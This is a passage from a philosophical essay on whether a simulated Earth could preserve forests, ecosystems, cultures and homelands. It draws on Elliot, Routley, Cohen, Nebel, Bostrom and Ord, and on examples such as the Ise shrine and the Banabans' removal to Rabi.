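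On a desire account that counts her attachment to these herons, she became worse off when they died during the night. A harm she could never detect is no odder than the case of the man with the photographs, whose money failed to protect the forest as soon as the loggers arrived, whether or not he ever heard about it.

On an objective list theory of well-being, she has kept some goods and lost others. Her husband has come with her and still loves her, so her marriage is intact. If the operators had replaced him with a simple program, she would have lost him without knowing it, which seems much worse. But she has lost a good deal of knowledge, because she is wrong about where she is and what happened to the Earth. To keep her ignorant, the operators might have to alter her memory whenever she came across a clue, which would damage her ability to run her own life.

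Hedonists have a good reply to judgements of this kind. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them have been deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than it would have if his beliefs had been true. But Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that moral considerations distort such comparisons, because a life that really contributes to the world is morally better even if it is no better for the person who lives it. Similarly, we may recoil from what happened to the woman because of the dead herons or the arrogance of whoever ordered the scan, and not because of any harm to her.

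That may be right, but it gives very little support to the people who ordered it. If what troubles us is the loss of the herons, then keeping her happy was never going to fix it. (Whether her later contentment could excuse moving her without asking is a separate question.)

### What "forest" would mean to people born inside

The woman's belief that there are herons on the estuary looks false, but her great-granddaughter, born in the simulation, may be right when she says the same words about the same birds.

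Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends partly on what its speakers have been in contact with, not only on what is in their heads. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill, it has not drawn a picture of him, because it has never had any contact with him. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied this to brains that have always lived in vats, with a computer supplying all their experiences. When one of these brains thinks "tree", it isn't thinking about trees, because it has never had even indirect contact with them. If its word refers to anything, it may refer to whatever in the computer causes its experiences of trees.

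The great-granddaughter has walked only in simulated forests. If nobody she knows has any connection with physical ones, her word "forest" presumably refers to the simulated kind. She is then right when she says that the forest is full of bluebells, and even that the Earth has always had forests, if "always" means only since her world began.

This doesn't help the operators keep a promise they made to us. If they promised that our descendants would have forests, they made that promise in our language, in which "forest" refers to the kind of thing we have been walking in. They don't fulfil it if our descendants merely call something else by the same name. A borrower who owes a thousand American dollars can't settle the debt with a thousand Hong Kong dollars, even though people in Hong Kong correctly call them dollars.

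The meaning of "forest" would change gradually if people brought the word with them. We can talk about dodos without having seen one because our word goes back through other speakers to people who had. A child in the simulation who learned "forest" from a grandmother who remembered physical woods could refer to those woods in the same way. If everyone knew about the move, they might use "forest" for both kinds and say "old forest" when the difference mattered. But if everyone had been moved while asleep, nobody would see a need for another word. They would use "forest" for simulated woods every day, and over generations the word would come to refer to those. Philosophers don't agree on how to tell how long that would take.

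This means that if the woman who woke up that March morning lived long enough, her statement "There are herons on the estuary" might change from false to true, although nothing had happened to any heron. The truth of what people say inside the simulation is therefore a poor guide to whether it has preserved what they cared about before they entered.

Desires would change along with the words. The great-granddaughter wants her forest to go on existing, and it does as long as the computer keeps working. If she learned about the physical forests, she might wish they still existed, as some people now wish mammoths did, but on most days she would want the trees at the end of her own road.

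## Whether a copied ecosystem has the value of the original

So far the simulated trees have mattered because somebody wanted trees, either the woman on the estuary or her great-granddaughter. An ecocentrist thinks a wood matters even when nobody wants anything from it, and will ask whether a copied wood matters in that way too.

### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person to survive the collapse of the world killing every animal and plant he can reach. Routley thought this would be plainly wrong, even if the killing were painless. Lamb (2018) explains in *The Last Man* that Routley was challenging a principle he found at the core of Western ethics, that people may do what they wish as long as they don't harm others and aren't likely to do themselves irreparable harm. The last man meets both conditions, so the principle would permit the killing.

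According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, some environmental ethicists see no need for a new kind of value, because human dependence on a healthy environment is reason enough to protect it. The last man thought experiment removes this reason. Nobody will live after him to miss the forests, and he won't miss them himself if he sets up machinery to destroy them after his death. If what he does is still wrong, it can't be because people have lost something useful. Many ecocentrists conclude that living things have final value, even when no one is there to observe them.

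Lamb points out that the example by itself shows at most that the last man does wrong on environmental grounds. Routley left open what those grounds were. He considered forbidding whatever would harm people if they were there, but wasn't satisfied with the idea. The philosopher Thomas Hill later suggested asking what sort of person would destroy a natural environment. We may be condemning the last man's arrogance or spite. But it is hard to see why destroying a forest should be more arrogant than smashing a heap of gravel, unless the forest is worth more.

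In 1903, G. E. Moore had asked readers to make a similar judgment, comparing the most beautiful world they could imagine with a world that was a heap of filth, if no human being could ever see either. He thought it better that the beautiful world exist. Lamb reports that by 1912 Moore doubted that anything could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling. Many people share the reaction that Routley relied on, but a person can lose it, as Moore did.

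Suppose the last man also has a computer simulating a forest at process-level fidelity. The simulated forest contains only plants, fungi and microbes, so that consciousness isn't at issue. If he fells the physical forest but leaves the computer on, does the simulation make the felling any less bad? If he then switches off the computer, has he done the same wrong again? Most people will probably mind the loss of the physical forest and hardly mind the loss of the simulated one. This reaction could be mere prejudice against a forest that doesn't look like one. An ecocentrist who shares it has to explain what the physical forest had that the simulated one lacks.

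### Forged landscapes

A copied ecosystem may lack some of the original's value because it has a different origin. *Faking Nature* (Elliot 1982) describes a company that wants to mine sand dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to restore the dunes afterwards. Elliot calls the claim that re-creating the dunes would fully make up for destroying them the "restoration thesis". He rejects it even for a perfect restoration, because he thinks a wild place's value depends partly on how it came to be there.

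He argues by analogy with art. Suppose the council wants to lay a sewer where a fragile sculpture stands in his garden, and its engineer promises a replica that no expert could tell from the original. The replica might be better than nothing, but he wouldn't accept it as full compensation. Someone who has been hoping for a Vermeer will be disappointed by an exact replica of one. And an owner may stop treasuring a delicate ornament, though its shape hasn't changed, on learning that the carver used the bone of a person killed for the purpose.

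Wild places also have a past, and Elliot thinks their continuity with it is what matters. Felling and replanting a forest breaks that continuity, but fencing a national park doesn't, because a fence prevents damage rather than repairing it. He claims only that a replanted forest lacks some of the original's value, not that it is worthless, and he accepts that other considerations may outweigh the loss. He also doesn't claim that everything natural is good, since diseases are natural.

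Elliot also ranks substitutes for wilderness, using a thought experiment in which a captor deceives John, a wilderness lover, in three ways. First, an experience machine gives John the impression of a splendid hike. Second, he walks among plastic gum trees, which Elliot regards as at most a minimal improvement. Third, he visits a forest restored after strip-mining, with real trees and returning animals. This forest has "incomparably more of value" than the plastic one, but still less than John thinks it has.

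A simulated forest is hard to place in this ranking. Suppose engineers copy a river valley at process-level fidelity, with its alders, mosses, otters, trout and a small snail that lives nowhere else. The physical valley is then lost. Unlike plastic trees, the copied alders grow, set seed and fall into the river. But they contain no wood, and a plastic tree at least stands outdoors, where a bird could nest in it. The digital valley seems worse than a replanted valley but better than John's experience machine, which needs to contain only as much forest as he notices. Whether it is better than plastic trees depends on whether one cares more about what a forest does or what it is made of.

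Elliot's argument is stronger against the digital valley than against a replanted one. People who replant a valley normally use seed from other alders, which share ancestors with the lost ones, and many of the insects and fungi return on their own. Nothing in the digital valley descends from anything that lived in the physical one. Its defenders could reply that the copy is closer to the past in its details, because a scan could record every ring of a particular alder and a new sapling has none of them. That is true, but a perfect replica of a Vermeer also reproduces every crack in the original, even though Vermeer never touched the replica.

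A review of *Faking Nature* on a personal website objects that forgery is a kind of deception, whereas people who restore landscapes aren't deceiving anyone. This is a good objection to the word "fake", but it doesn't affect the sculpture example, in which the owner knows about the replica and still feels a loss. Telling everyone about the simulation would likewise remove the deception but not the loss. The review also objects that Elliot infers that natural places are more valuable from some people valuing them more. This is a fair criticism of an argument for final value, but it matters less to whether a simulation would satisfy people who want to stay, because they are often the people who value natural places more.

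In lecture notes on *Faking Nature*, Hettinger asks whether the human contribution to a landscape might fade over time. Ten thousand years after a wood is replanted, very little in it might still reflect the planters' choices. The digital valley could drift just as far from the engineers' original data, but every change in it would still follow their rules for how a cell works.

### Nature as an artifact

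In *The Big Lie* (1992), the philosopher Eric Katz goes further than Elliot. He compares restoration to putting furniture over a stain in the carpet, and he thinks our confidence in repairing ecosystems feeds the dream of dominating nature. He sees a restored landscape as "an artifact created to meet human satisfactions and interests" (quoted in Hettinger, *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature*) rather than an inferior kind of nature. Hettinger also reports Stanley Kane's complaint that restorers leave no enclave free of human control. *Geoengineering, Restoration, and the Construction of Nature* (Katz and Hargrove, 2015) applies the argument to deliberate changes to the climate, which would turn the world into a garden or a zoo that people had to keep managing for their own purposes.

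A simulated valley fits this description better than any garden, because its operator has more control than a gardener. Nettles can spread through a garden while the gardener is away for a month, but the operator can pause the simulated nettles, delete them or restore the valley to its state a month earlier. If the operator promised never to interfere, the simulated otters might live as freely as wild otters, but their freedom would still depend on the operator's policy.

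Hettinger's notes on *The Big Lie* show an awkward consequence of Katz's argument. If restoring an ecosystem turns it into an artifact, Katz can support cleaning up a polluted river for the sake of the people who use it, but apparently not for the river's own sake. This counts against the argument as a general account of restoration, but it doesn't help anyone defend a simulation, because the river still exists after a clean-up and can benefit from it.

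Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison with forgery and distinguishes two kinds of restoration. In a malicious restoration, somebody uses the promise of repair to justify doing the damage, as Elliot's miners do. In a benevolent one, people repair past damage that was not justified this way. The reason for copying the valley therefore matters. Engineers who copy it because a gamma-ray burst is about to sterilize it are in the benevolent position, while those who copy it because they want its minerals are in the malicious one, although the software may be identical.

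Light has also argued that restoration can repair people's relationship with nature. Volunteers who clear weeds from a prairie get to know it, and their work can help it recover its independence. This is convincing for prairies, because the grasses keep growing after the volunteers leave. Simulated volunteers could have the same experience in the digital valley, but the valley could never become independent, because it can't exist outside the machine.

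In a different reply to Katz, the philosopher Steven Vogel denies that artifacts are simply under our control. He argues that anyone who builds something sets off processes they didn't create and can't fully predict. Bridges rust, and pigeons move into railway stations. Software can also do things its author never planned. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) describes Tierra, a virtual world made by the tropical botanist Tom Ray, in which strings of code copied themselves and competed for computer memory. Some strings evolved that lacked copying instructions and, like parasites, used those of other strings.

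Vogel is right that making something is different from controlling it. But nobody chose the chemistry that makes a bridge rust, whereas Ray chose the rules that produced the parasites, and engineers would choose the rules of the digital valley.

### Plastic trees

After officials in Los Angeles put plastic trees along a road, Martin Krieger guessed in *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (*Science*, 1973) that very little was wrong with them. He argued that people learn which places to think of as rare or natural, so planners could teach them to enjoy substitutes. Money that would have gone into preserving a rare landscape could then do more for people who would never have visited it.

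Krieger's argument for artificial trees is much stronger when the trees are digital. A plastic tree doesn't drop leaves or feed caterpillars, and anyone who walks up to it can tell it is fake. In a process-level simulation, the inhabitants would see leaves fall and caterpillars feed, and children born there would not need to be taught to enjoy them. However, the argument still concerns only what people can come to enjoy. If nothing else mattered, the last man would be doing nothing wrong. People who can learn to like substitutes can presumably also learn to like the valley they already have.

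### Whether simulated organisms would be alive

The simplest complaint about plastic trees is that they aren't alive. An ecocentrist who makes the same complaint about the digital alders has to reject strong artificial life, the claim that programming a computer in the right way can create living organisms as well as models of them. Christopher Langton, one of the founders of artificial life research, hoped to build models so lifelike that they would become examples of life.

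*Learning from functionalism* (Sober, 1992) distinguishes this hope from an ordinary use of computers in biology. When the equations for a fish population are too hard to solve, a biologist can simulate the population from chosen starting values without believing that there are fish in the computer. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, another sceptic, wrote that virtual organisms are no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot.

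In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, Olson (1997) asks which thing is supposed to be alive, a question enthusiasts tend to skip, and considers four candidates.

If the organism is a pattern of information, like a program as distinct from any copy of it, then it isn't alive, because a pattern can't grow or die. Calling the pattern alive would be like counting the species of Asian elephants as another animal, in addition to the individual elephants.

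A simulated elephant might instead be a process in the computer. But a real elephant's metabolism is also a complicated process, so it should be a living thing too. We would then have to count two elephants, the animal and its metabolism, wherever we thought there was one.

Or the programmer might have created another world where the organism lives. Olson asks why, in that case, Tolkien didn't create a planet with hobbits on it by writing *The Hobbit*. A program contains far more detail than a novel, but adding detail to a description doesn't make the thing it describes exist.

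The remaining possibility is that the organism is part of the computer's hardware. It would be a spidery object of metal and silicon, and it would leave behind "a wiry corpse" when the program stopped. Olson considers this the most defensible version of the claim, and calls it bold but not obviously absurd.

If an ordinary computer ran the digital valley, the same chip might update an otter, then the trout in its mouth, then the river. It is hard to believe that a piece of silicon is part of an otter for one millionth of a second and part of a trout for the next. Chalmers could reply that the otter is a data structure and doesn't need its own chip. Olson could then ask why this data structure is an animal and not just a very detailed description of one.

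Bedau notes in *What is Life?* that biologists have no precise definition of life. Such a definition might settle the matter. Boden lists the properties people usually mention when they describe life, and a simulation can have some of them more easily than others.

Metabolism is the hardest, and she distinguishes three senses of it. In the weakest, an organism has a metabolism if it depends on energy to exist. The digital otter passes, because it stops existing when somebody pulls the plug. In the second sense an organism has its own store of energy, which it spends and has to replace. The digital otter gets hungry after a swim, but its store is only simulated, and the computer draws its electricity from the same socket whether or not the otter has eaten. (Grey Walter's robot tortoises, built around 1950, did better than this, since they broke off what they were doing to recharge real batteries.)

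Biologists normally use "metabolism" in a stronger sense, the third that Boden distinguishes, in which an organism uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body. Boden concludes that no virtual creature does this, even if the program models its biochemistry. A defender of the simulation might answer that the simulated otter does build its body, out of simulated trout. As with digestion, this is enough if only the pattern matters, but Boden's third sense requires a physical body.

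On reproduction, Ray's strings of code have a better claim to be alive than the far more sophisticated otters. The strings copied themselves in real computer memory rather than modeling the reproduction of something else, and a string that secured more memory could leave more copies. When a digital otter has cubs, the program works out what an otter's cells would do and adds the cubs to its data. This is reproduction of a sort, because the cubs' data come from their mother's. But she competes for simulated fish, and catching plenty of them doesn't win her any memory. Making a simulation more faithful to the Earth's animals may therefore improve its creatures as models without strengthening their claim to be alive.

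Evolution is the easiest test to pass, since it requires only copying, variation and selection. If digital otters with denser fur leave more cubs, the population will change for the same reason that a physical one would. But Boden gives reasons to doubt that evolution belongs in the definition of life. A mule is alive although it is sterile, and a newly engineered organism that could never vary might be alive too. Evolving also doesn't seem to be enough to make something alive. Engineers often let a computer breed rival solutions to a design problem, and nobody thinks those solutions are alive.

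The remaining test is whether a simulated organism has a good of its own. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022), a survey of theories about which nonhuman things have value, describes the view of Paul Taylor and others that each living thing pursues its own good in its own way, and calls this striving "conation". An alder can do badly without feeling anything. A car can also do badly if nobody changes the oil, but only by the standards of people who want to drive it.

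The first digital alders would grow towards the simulated light because engineers had copied trees that grew towards light. After thousands of generations of selection in the simulation, their descendants would do so because it had helped their digital ancestors survive and reproduce. On this test, the case that a digital alder has a good of its own might get stronger with time. Owe and colleagues think that computational organisms could conceivably have conation, and leave the question of whether any do to future research.

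### One valley under several theories

Owe and colleagues sort theories of value using two distinctions. The first is between natural and artificial things, which they admit is blurry. The second is between theories that start from what people (or other beings with moral views) care about and theories on which certain things matter whatever anyone thinks.

Wild animals have a strong claim to intrinsic value on the first kind of theory, which makes that value depend on people's attitudes. In one survey, 81 percent of American adults believed that wildlife has intrinsic value. Hardly anyone has studied whether people would say the same of digital wildlife, so the result may not apply to the copied otters. On the second kind of theory, the last man acts wrongly even if he has persuaded himself that forests are worthless. Versions of this theory differ on whether the digital valley has intrinsic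 value.

If sentience is what matters, the valley's value lies in its otters, trout and birds, and possibly its insects. If functionalists are right about experience, a digital otter enjoys sliding down a bank as much as a physical otter would, and its enjoyment and pain matter just as much. If they are wrong, the digital valley has no value of this kind. Either way, the moss matters only for what it does for the animals, as it did in the physical valley. The operator could replace the moss with a formula without losing any of this value, provided that the animals' experiences stayed the same, so this view gives little reason to insist on process-level fidelity for plants.

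A theory that values all life includes the digital moss only if the moss is alive. It is not alive if life requires a metabolism in Boden's strongest sense. If having a good of its own is enough, the simulated valley could contain billions of things that matter. Some versions of the theory value life only in a wild state without human interference. Owe and colleagues point out that under these versions, artificial life could have no value even if it were alive.

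The snail is the clearest test case for theories about species. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston values a species as a unique form of life with a unique evolutionary history. The digital snails have the right shell and habits and a record of the right genome, but they don't descend from physical snails. If a species is a line of descent, this one ended when the last physical snail died, and a conservation biologist would list it as extinct. Someone who thinks of a species as a type could say it had survived in a new medium. Most people who work to save snails would probably find that hard to accept, though they would welcome the data if anyone could use it to bring back living snails.

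Theories that value ecosystems as wholes are more favourable to the simulation. Owe and colleagues suggest that if an ecosystem matters for its web of relationships, its support for life and its creativity, then natural and artificial ones may matter in similar ways. A simulation with process-level fidelity would reproduce all those relationships as patterns of cause and effect. Alder roots would hold the bank together, and the river would get muddier if a disease killed the trees. But the physical ecosystem was also connected to places beyond it. Its river carried silt to the sea, and its swallows flew to Africa. The copy can keep those connections only if the engineers copy the sea and Africa too, and even then it will not help sustain whatever is left of the physical ones.

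It is also hard to say where the digital ecosystem stops. Owe and colleagues suggest that the environment of a computer-based organism might include the hardware and the energy that runs it. On that description, the digital otters' ecosystem includes cooling fans, power cables and a few technicians. An ecocentrist could value such an ecosystem, but it would be very unlike the valley.

If the operator runs the valley on ten machines and the copies never diverge, diversity does not increase, because every copy contains the same things. There may be ten times as much pleasure, though, if each digital otter's pleasure counts. A physical valley elsewhere with different beetles would add diversity. Someone who cares about diversity therefore has a reason to let the copies develop separately, but someone who cares about fidelity to the original may want to stop them from drifting.

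A few philosophers think almost everything has intrinsic value. Luciano Floridi, for example, suggests that there may be no good reason to deny it to anything that contains information. The digital valley contains an enormous amount of information, but so would a traffic model on the same computer, so Floridi's view doesn't do much to show that the digital valley has the value an ecocentrist sees in the original.

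The theory that values evolutionary history is the hardest to apply. In *Greening the Universe* (2022), Owe mainly wants to protect the Earth's ecosphere and its continuing story. She isn't attached to its present state, and she would like to see life from Earth flourish in artificial habitats in space, even if life and ecosystems there became fundamentally different from those we know. She allows that technological design might eventually merge with natural evolution or replace it. An ecocentrist this flexible might count the digital valley as the next stage of the story.

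But the habitats Owe recommends would presumably hold the descendants of organisms from Earth. If settlers took otters to a space station, cubs born there would have a line of parents going back to the first cells. The digital otters were made from a scan, which breaks that line. Whether this ends the evolutionary story depends on what kind of continuity the story needs. Two chess players can stop a game, set up the same position on another board and carry on with the same game, because only the position and the rules matter. A family needs descendants to continue. If its last member dies without children, the family has died out, even if somebody with complete records could invent convincing grandchildren. Evolution is more like the family, because it has usually worked through parents and offspring, and an ecocentrist who values it for that reason will think that the valley's part in it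 is over.

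## Why an equally good copy of a culture or homeland can still be a loss

Suppose an ecocentrist agrees that the digital valley is worth exactly as much as the physical one. She could still refuse to exchange them, simply because the physical valley already exists. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this was often the right attitude to valuable things, though many economists would call it irrational.

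Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. In one example, someone destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one and is happy with the result. Cohen thinks this person has mistreated the first statue by valuing it only as a vessel for beauty. Anyone who cares about statues, and not just about the amount of beauty in the world, will be sorry that it has gone.

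### Particular value and personal value

Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount of value in it. A thing has particular value if it is valuable as the very thing it is, which gives anybody a reason to keep it. It has personal value if it matters to someone because of that person's history with it. Cohen's example of personal value was a pencil eraser he had used since he was a young lecturer. He would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for one just like it, but he didn't expect anyone else to care.

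If a council planned to demolish an old stone quay on an estuary and build an equally handsome one, a first-time visitor could be sorry to hear it. A woman who lives there would have a further reason to be sorry, because her grandfather taught her to tie up a boat at that quay. The visitor can respect her reason without sharing it.

Moving to a simulation would affect the two kinds of value differently. If the woman survives the move, she will remember her grandfather, but he never stood on the simulated quay. She may grow fond of it anyway, as people do of a house rebuilt after a fire. Her great-granddaughter will learn to tie up a boat there, and it will have as much personal value for her as the old quay had for the woman. Personal value can return in a generation or two. The simulated quay may also come to have particular value of its own, but the particular value of the old quay will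 be lost.

Cohen's third, briefer idea is that we must accept some things as given. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) quotes Cohen's remark that "the attitude of universal mastery over everything is repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". A simulated Earth comes close to that limit, since its operators could change anything in it.

### The argument against an even exchange

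Applied to a simulated Earth that is stipulated to be as valuable as ours, Cohen's argument goes like this:

1. If an existing thing has final value, we have some reason to keep it, even when something equally valuable could replace it.
2. The Earth, with the homelands and cultures on it, has final value.
3. Moving everyone into the simulation and dismantling the Earth would destroy it, and many of those homelands and cultures.
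4. The simulation would be exactly as valuable, so the exchange would bring no gain in value.
5. So we have a reason against the exchange and, as far as the value of the two worlds goes, no reason for it.

The argument works even if our reason for keeping the Earth is weak. If two jobs are otherwise equally good but one would mean leaving your city, liking the city even a little is reason enough to take the other. Anyone defending the exchange must therefore deny that we have any reason to keep the Earth, or deny that the move would destroy what we have reason to keep. The second reply is more promising for cultures than for physical places such as quays.

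### Whether this is only status quo bias

Those who deny that there is any reason to prefer the original usually say that people cling to whatever they happen to have. *Question of conservatism* (2008), a philosophy blog post, argues that love distorts our preferences in ways that are fortunate but perhaps not strictly rational, and that Cohen turns this bias into a principle that he applies to things we have no connection with.

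There is good evidence that people tend to favor what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 percent chose to keep the less reliable service, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one. It is hard to believe that each group just happened to have the service that suited it.

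The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a test for status quo bias. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, such as human intelligence, Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good to decrease it. If the person thinks that would be bad too, they must think the present level is better than the levels on either side. Few levels can be better than their neighbours, so this would be a surprising coincidence, and the person ought to explain it. A good explanation might be the difficulty of changing over or a risk of disaster. If the person can't offer one, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

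The test is awkward to apply to a simulated Earth because it needs a quantity that can go up or down. The share of human lives lived entirely in simulations can only go up, since as far as we know it is zero. It is much less of a coincidence for the best level to be at the end of a scale than at a particular point in the middle.

A natural alternative is to swap the two worlds. Imagine a people who have knowingly lived in a simulation for ten thousand years. They have rivers, songs and burial mounds. Engineers outside offer them physical bodies on a physical planet that will be exactly as valuable as the simulation. The engineers will then switch the simulation off.

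Suppose a woman who wants to stay on the Earth thinks these people should accept a physical world that is new to them. Her preference for a physical world then can't be a status quo bias, but it doesn't rest on Cohen's argument either. She must think a physical world is better in some way, which contradicts the stipulation that the two worlds are equally valuable. To support that view, she needs an argument about living things or contact with reality.

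If she thinks they should refuse, her answers in both cases follow Cohen's principle. Bostrom and Ord would suspect her of bias, because she favours whichever world is already there. She can admit that preference and reply that each people would be destroying something valuable for no gain. Many people who want to stay will probably feel drawn to both answers, which suggests they have two separate reasons for staying.

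Bostrom and Ord also have a more demanding version, the double reversal test. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the effect. Almost everyone would accept the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless somebody adds more poison, which nobody would do. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for the therapy would be strong even if there had never been any poison.

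We can tell a similar story about the Earth. Volcanic ash makes the surface uninhabitable for five hundred years, and everyone moves into a simulation. When the ash clears, their descendants could return to the physical planet, but they would have to close the simulation. If they ought to stay inside, the test suggests that we should move in now, even without an eruption.

Cohen's principle implies that a reason to stay in the simulation later is not a reason to enter it now. After five hundred years, the descendants have built towns inside the simulation and buried their parents there, so leaving would destroy something. Before the first move, the simulation contained nothing that anyone could lose, while the Earth contained a great deal. The critic can reply that people show the same bias at both dates, but the story gives no independent reason to call their preference a bias.

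Bostrom and Ord allow for this kind of reply. They discuss only whether consequences are good, setting aside the possibility of other moral constraints. They also note that their simpler test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, and replacing the Earth would be one.

### Nebel's partial rescue

Cohen denied that Bostrom and Ord's criticism applied to him. The philosopher Jacob Nebel thinks it does, because Cohen's principle systematically favours the status quo, but he argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational.

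Nebel uses the Book of Job to show why an equally good replacement can still be a loss. God allows Satan to destroy Job's family, and Job later has ten more children. However good the new children are, Job has reason to wish that the first ten had lived. Nebel contrasts this with a genie who offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right, with new road signs and no confusion or accidents. Many people would see no reason to stay on the left just because the British drive there now. The difference is that Job's children, unlike driving on the left, are valuable for their own sake. So people who want to stay can rationally prefer the existing Earth to an equally good copy if the Earth is also valuable in this way.

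Nebel says that Cohen's principle only partly defends someone who fails the reversal test, because other reasons may outweigh the one it gives her. He also warns that people may use the principle to excuse a preference they would have had anyway, especially when the status quo includes injustice. For example, a landlord may defend his tenants' traditional way of life mainly to protect his rent. Cohen's principle gives us no reason to preserve injustice or harm, and Nebel thinks that injustice and harm usually matter more than preserving what is valuable.

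In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) doubts that Cohen has fully explained why we should keep valuable things. Respecting a thing for its own sake doesn't always mean preserving it. Nobody needs to make a sandcastle last forever. Cohen's principle also has trouble with restoration. Nebel imagines that All Souls, Cohen's old Oxford college, has turned itself into a Christian rock record label. If the change were reversible, Cohen would surely want to reverse it, but his principle gives him a reason to preserve the label, as long as it has some value of its own.

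Nebel proposes instead that we should preserve a thing worth caring about when preservation is good for it. Bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem, just as being killed is bad for a person. But an ecosystem that never exists isn't harmed by its absence, so we have no reason to create a replacement for its own sake. On this view, dismantling the Earth would harm it, whereas the simulation would not be harmed if we never built it. The argument depends on the claim that things can go well or badly for an ecosystem, and Nebel acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about that.

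*Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain ordinary properties of a thing directly warrant keeping it, so keeping it can be justified without defending status quo bias.

### How much better a replacement would have to be

Cohen never claimed that we should keep everything. The philosopher Ralf Bader, who reviewed the book containing Cohen's essay, sets out the condition for replacing one thing with another. According to Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen's view implies that *y* should replace *x* only if

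*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*),

where *x* and *y* are the values of the two things in themselves and Δ(*x*) is the particular value of the existing one. Suppose the Earth is worth 100 units and has a particular value of 10. A simulation worth 100 would bring no gain, and one worth 108 would not bring enough. One worth 112 would be a justified replacement, if nothing else counted against it.

These units are invented, and nobody has worked out real ones. In a passage quoted by Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen tells readers not to expect him to say how far the conservative truth should give way to others. Harry partly disagrees with him about this. Still, some cases are fairly clear. Getting a slightly better statue doesn't justify losing the existing one, while ending slavery easily justifies losing some fine customs along with it.

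The gain to weigh against the Earth's particular value is whatever a simulation offers beyond the best we could achieve without destroying the Earth. A simulation in which no child ever died of malaria would be a very large gain over the Earth as it is, but doctors might end malaria here too. The remaining gain might still be large if, for example, ageing turned out to be easy to stop in simulated people but impossible to stop in biological ones.

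Bader sees a problem with this way of weighing value. Suppose the operators mistakenly move everyone into the simulation worth 108. Once it exists, it has a particular value too, say another 10. Moving on to the simulation worth 112 would gain 4 but lose that 10, so everyone should stay. The operators should have chosen the simulation worth 112 at the start, but this reasoning gives them no grounds for correcting their mistake afterwards. It could also count against taking people home from a simulation they had been pressured into entering. Bader suggests thinking of existing things as having a status we must respect, rather than as carrying extra units of value.

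Cohen's principle allows for things that naturally end, such as bonfires, and gives us no reason to keep things that are simply bad. It also doesn't count against copying something that nobody can save. If the Earth will be destroyed whatever we do, refusing to build the simulation won't save it.

### Rebuilding the shrine at Ise

Cohen's argument only works if the exchange would destroy what we have reason to keep. That is clearly true of a stone quay, but a new performance of a song is still the song, not an inferior replica. Many parts of a culture are like songs in this way, and a simulated community could go on singing, cooking and speaking Welsh. So perhaps the culture would move into the simulation with its people and would not need to be replaced.

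The Grand Shrine at Ise in Japan is the usual example of continuity through practice. About every twenty years, carpenters build new main halls on empty plots beside the old ones, using fresh cypress and the same designs. Priests move the deity across at night, and workers then take down the old halls and send much of the timber to other shrines. Craftspeople also remake the shrine's treasures, including its swords and robes. The custom dates from 690. The most recent rebuilding was in 2013, and ceremonies for the next, due in 2033, began in 2025.

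The shrine could reasonably be called thirteen years old or more than thirteen hundred. The wood is new, but carpenters who worked on one rebuilding can teach those who will work on the next. Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than a century in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but people later resumed it. If Cohen's principle applies here, it protects the practice of rebuilding rather than any one set of beams. Keeping the present halls for ever would end that practice, which is the thing most worth preserving.

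A simulation could continue much of this. If the carpenters survived the move, they could cut simulated cypress in 2033 and teach their apprentices as before. Their tradition would have a better claim to be the same one than the digital otters had to belong to the old line, because its teachers would have learned at the physical shrine. The deity is more of a problem, because tradition holds that the inner shrine houses a sacred mirror, which the priests carry into each new hall and do not remake. They could carry a simulated mirror into a simulated hall, but the physical one would have stayed behind. The new hall also always stands beside the old one, at Ise. Worshippers and priests, not engineers, would have to decide whether a ceremony in a computer continued theirs.

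### Land that is also kin

Other traditions are much harder to move. Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux writer, argued in *God Is Red* (1973) that American Indians give places the highest possible meaning, whereas Western Christianity tends to organize its beliefs around events in time. A religion whose obligations are tied to a particular mountain is hard to practise anywhere else, unlike one centred on a story, which people can take with them.

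The Aboriginal philosopher Mary Graham wrote in a 1999 essay that Aboriginal thought has two basic principles, that the land is the law and that you are not alone in the world. On her account, people's relations with one another follow from their relation to the land. In Māori, *whenua* means both land and placenta, and many families bury a child's placenta in their ancestral ground. These traditions differ, but both treat the land as more than a replaceable setting for a culture.

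The people of Banaba, a small island in what is now Kiribati, know what a replacement homeland is like. Katerina Teaiwa, a scholar of Banaban descent, tells their story in *Consuming Ocean Island* (2014). A British company began mining phosphate on Banaba in 1900, and over eighty years miners shipped away about 22 million tons of the island, mostly to fertilize farms in Australia and New Zealand. In 1945 the colonial authorities moved most Banabans to Rabi, a much larger island in Fiji with more water and better soil. The settlers named their four villages there after the four they had left.

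Rabi was an improvement by many ordinary measures, and Banabans have kept a distinct identity there, with dances that tell of the mining and the move. But Teaiwa explains that the word *te aba* means the land and the people together. For someone who uses it that way, shipping phosphate to Australia took away part of the people, and building excellent villages on Rabi doesn't bring that part back.

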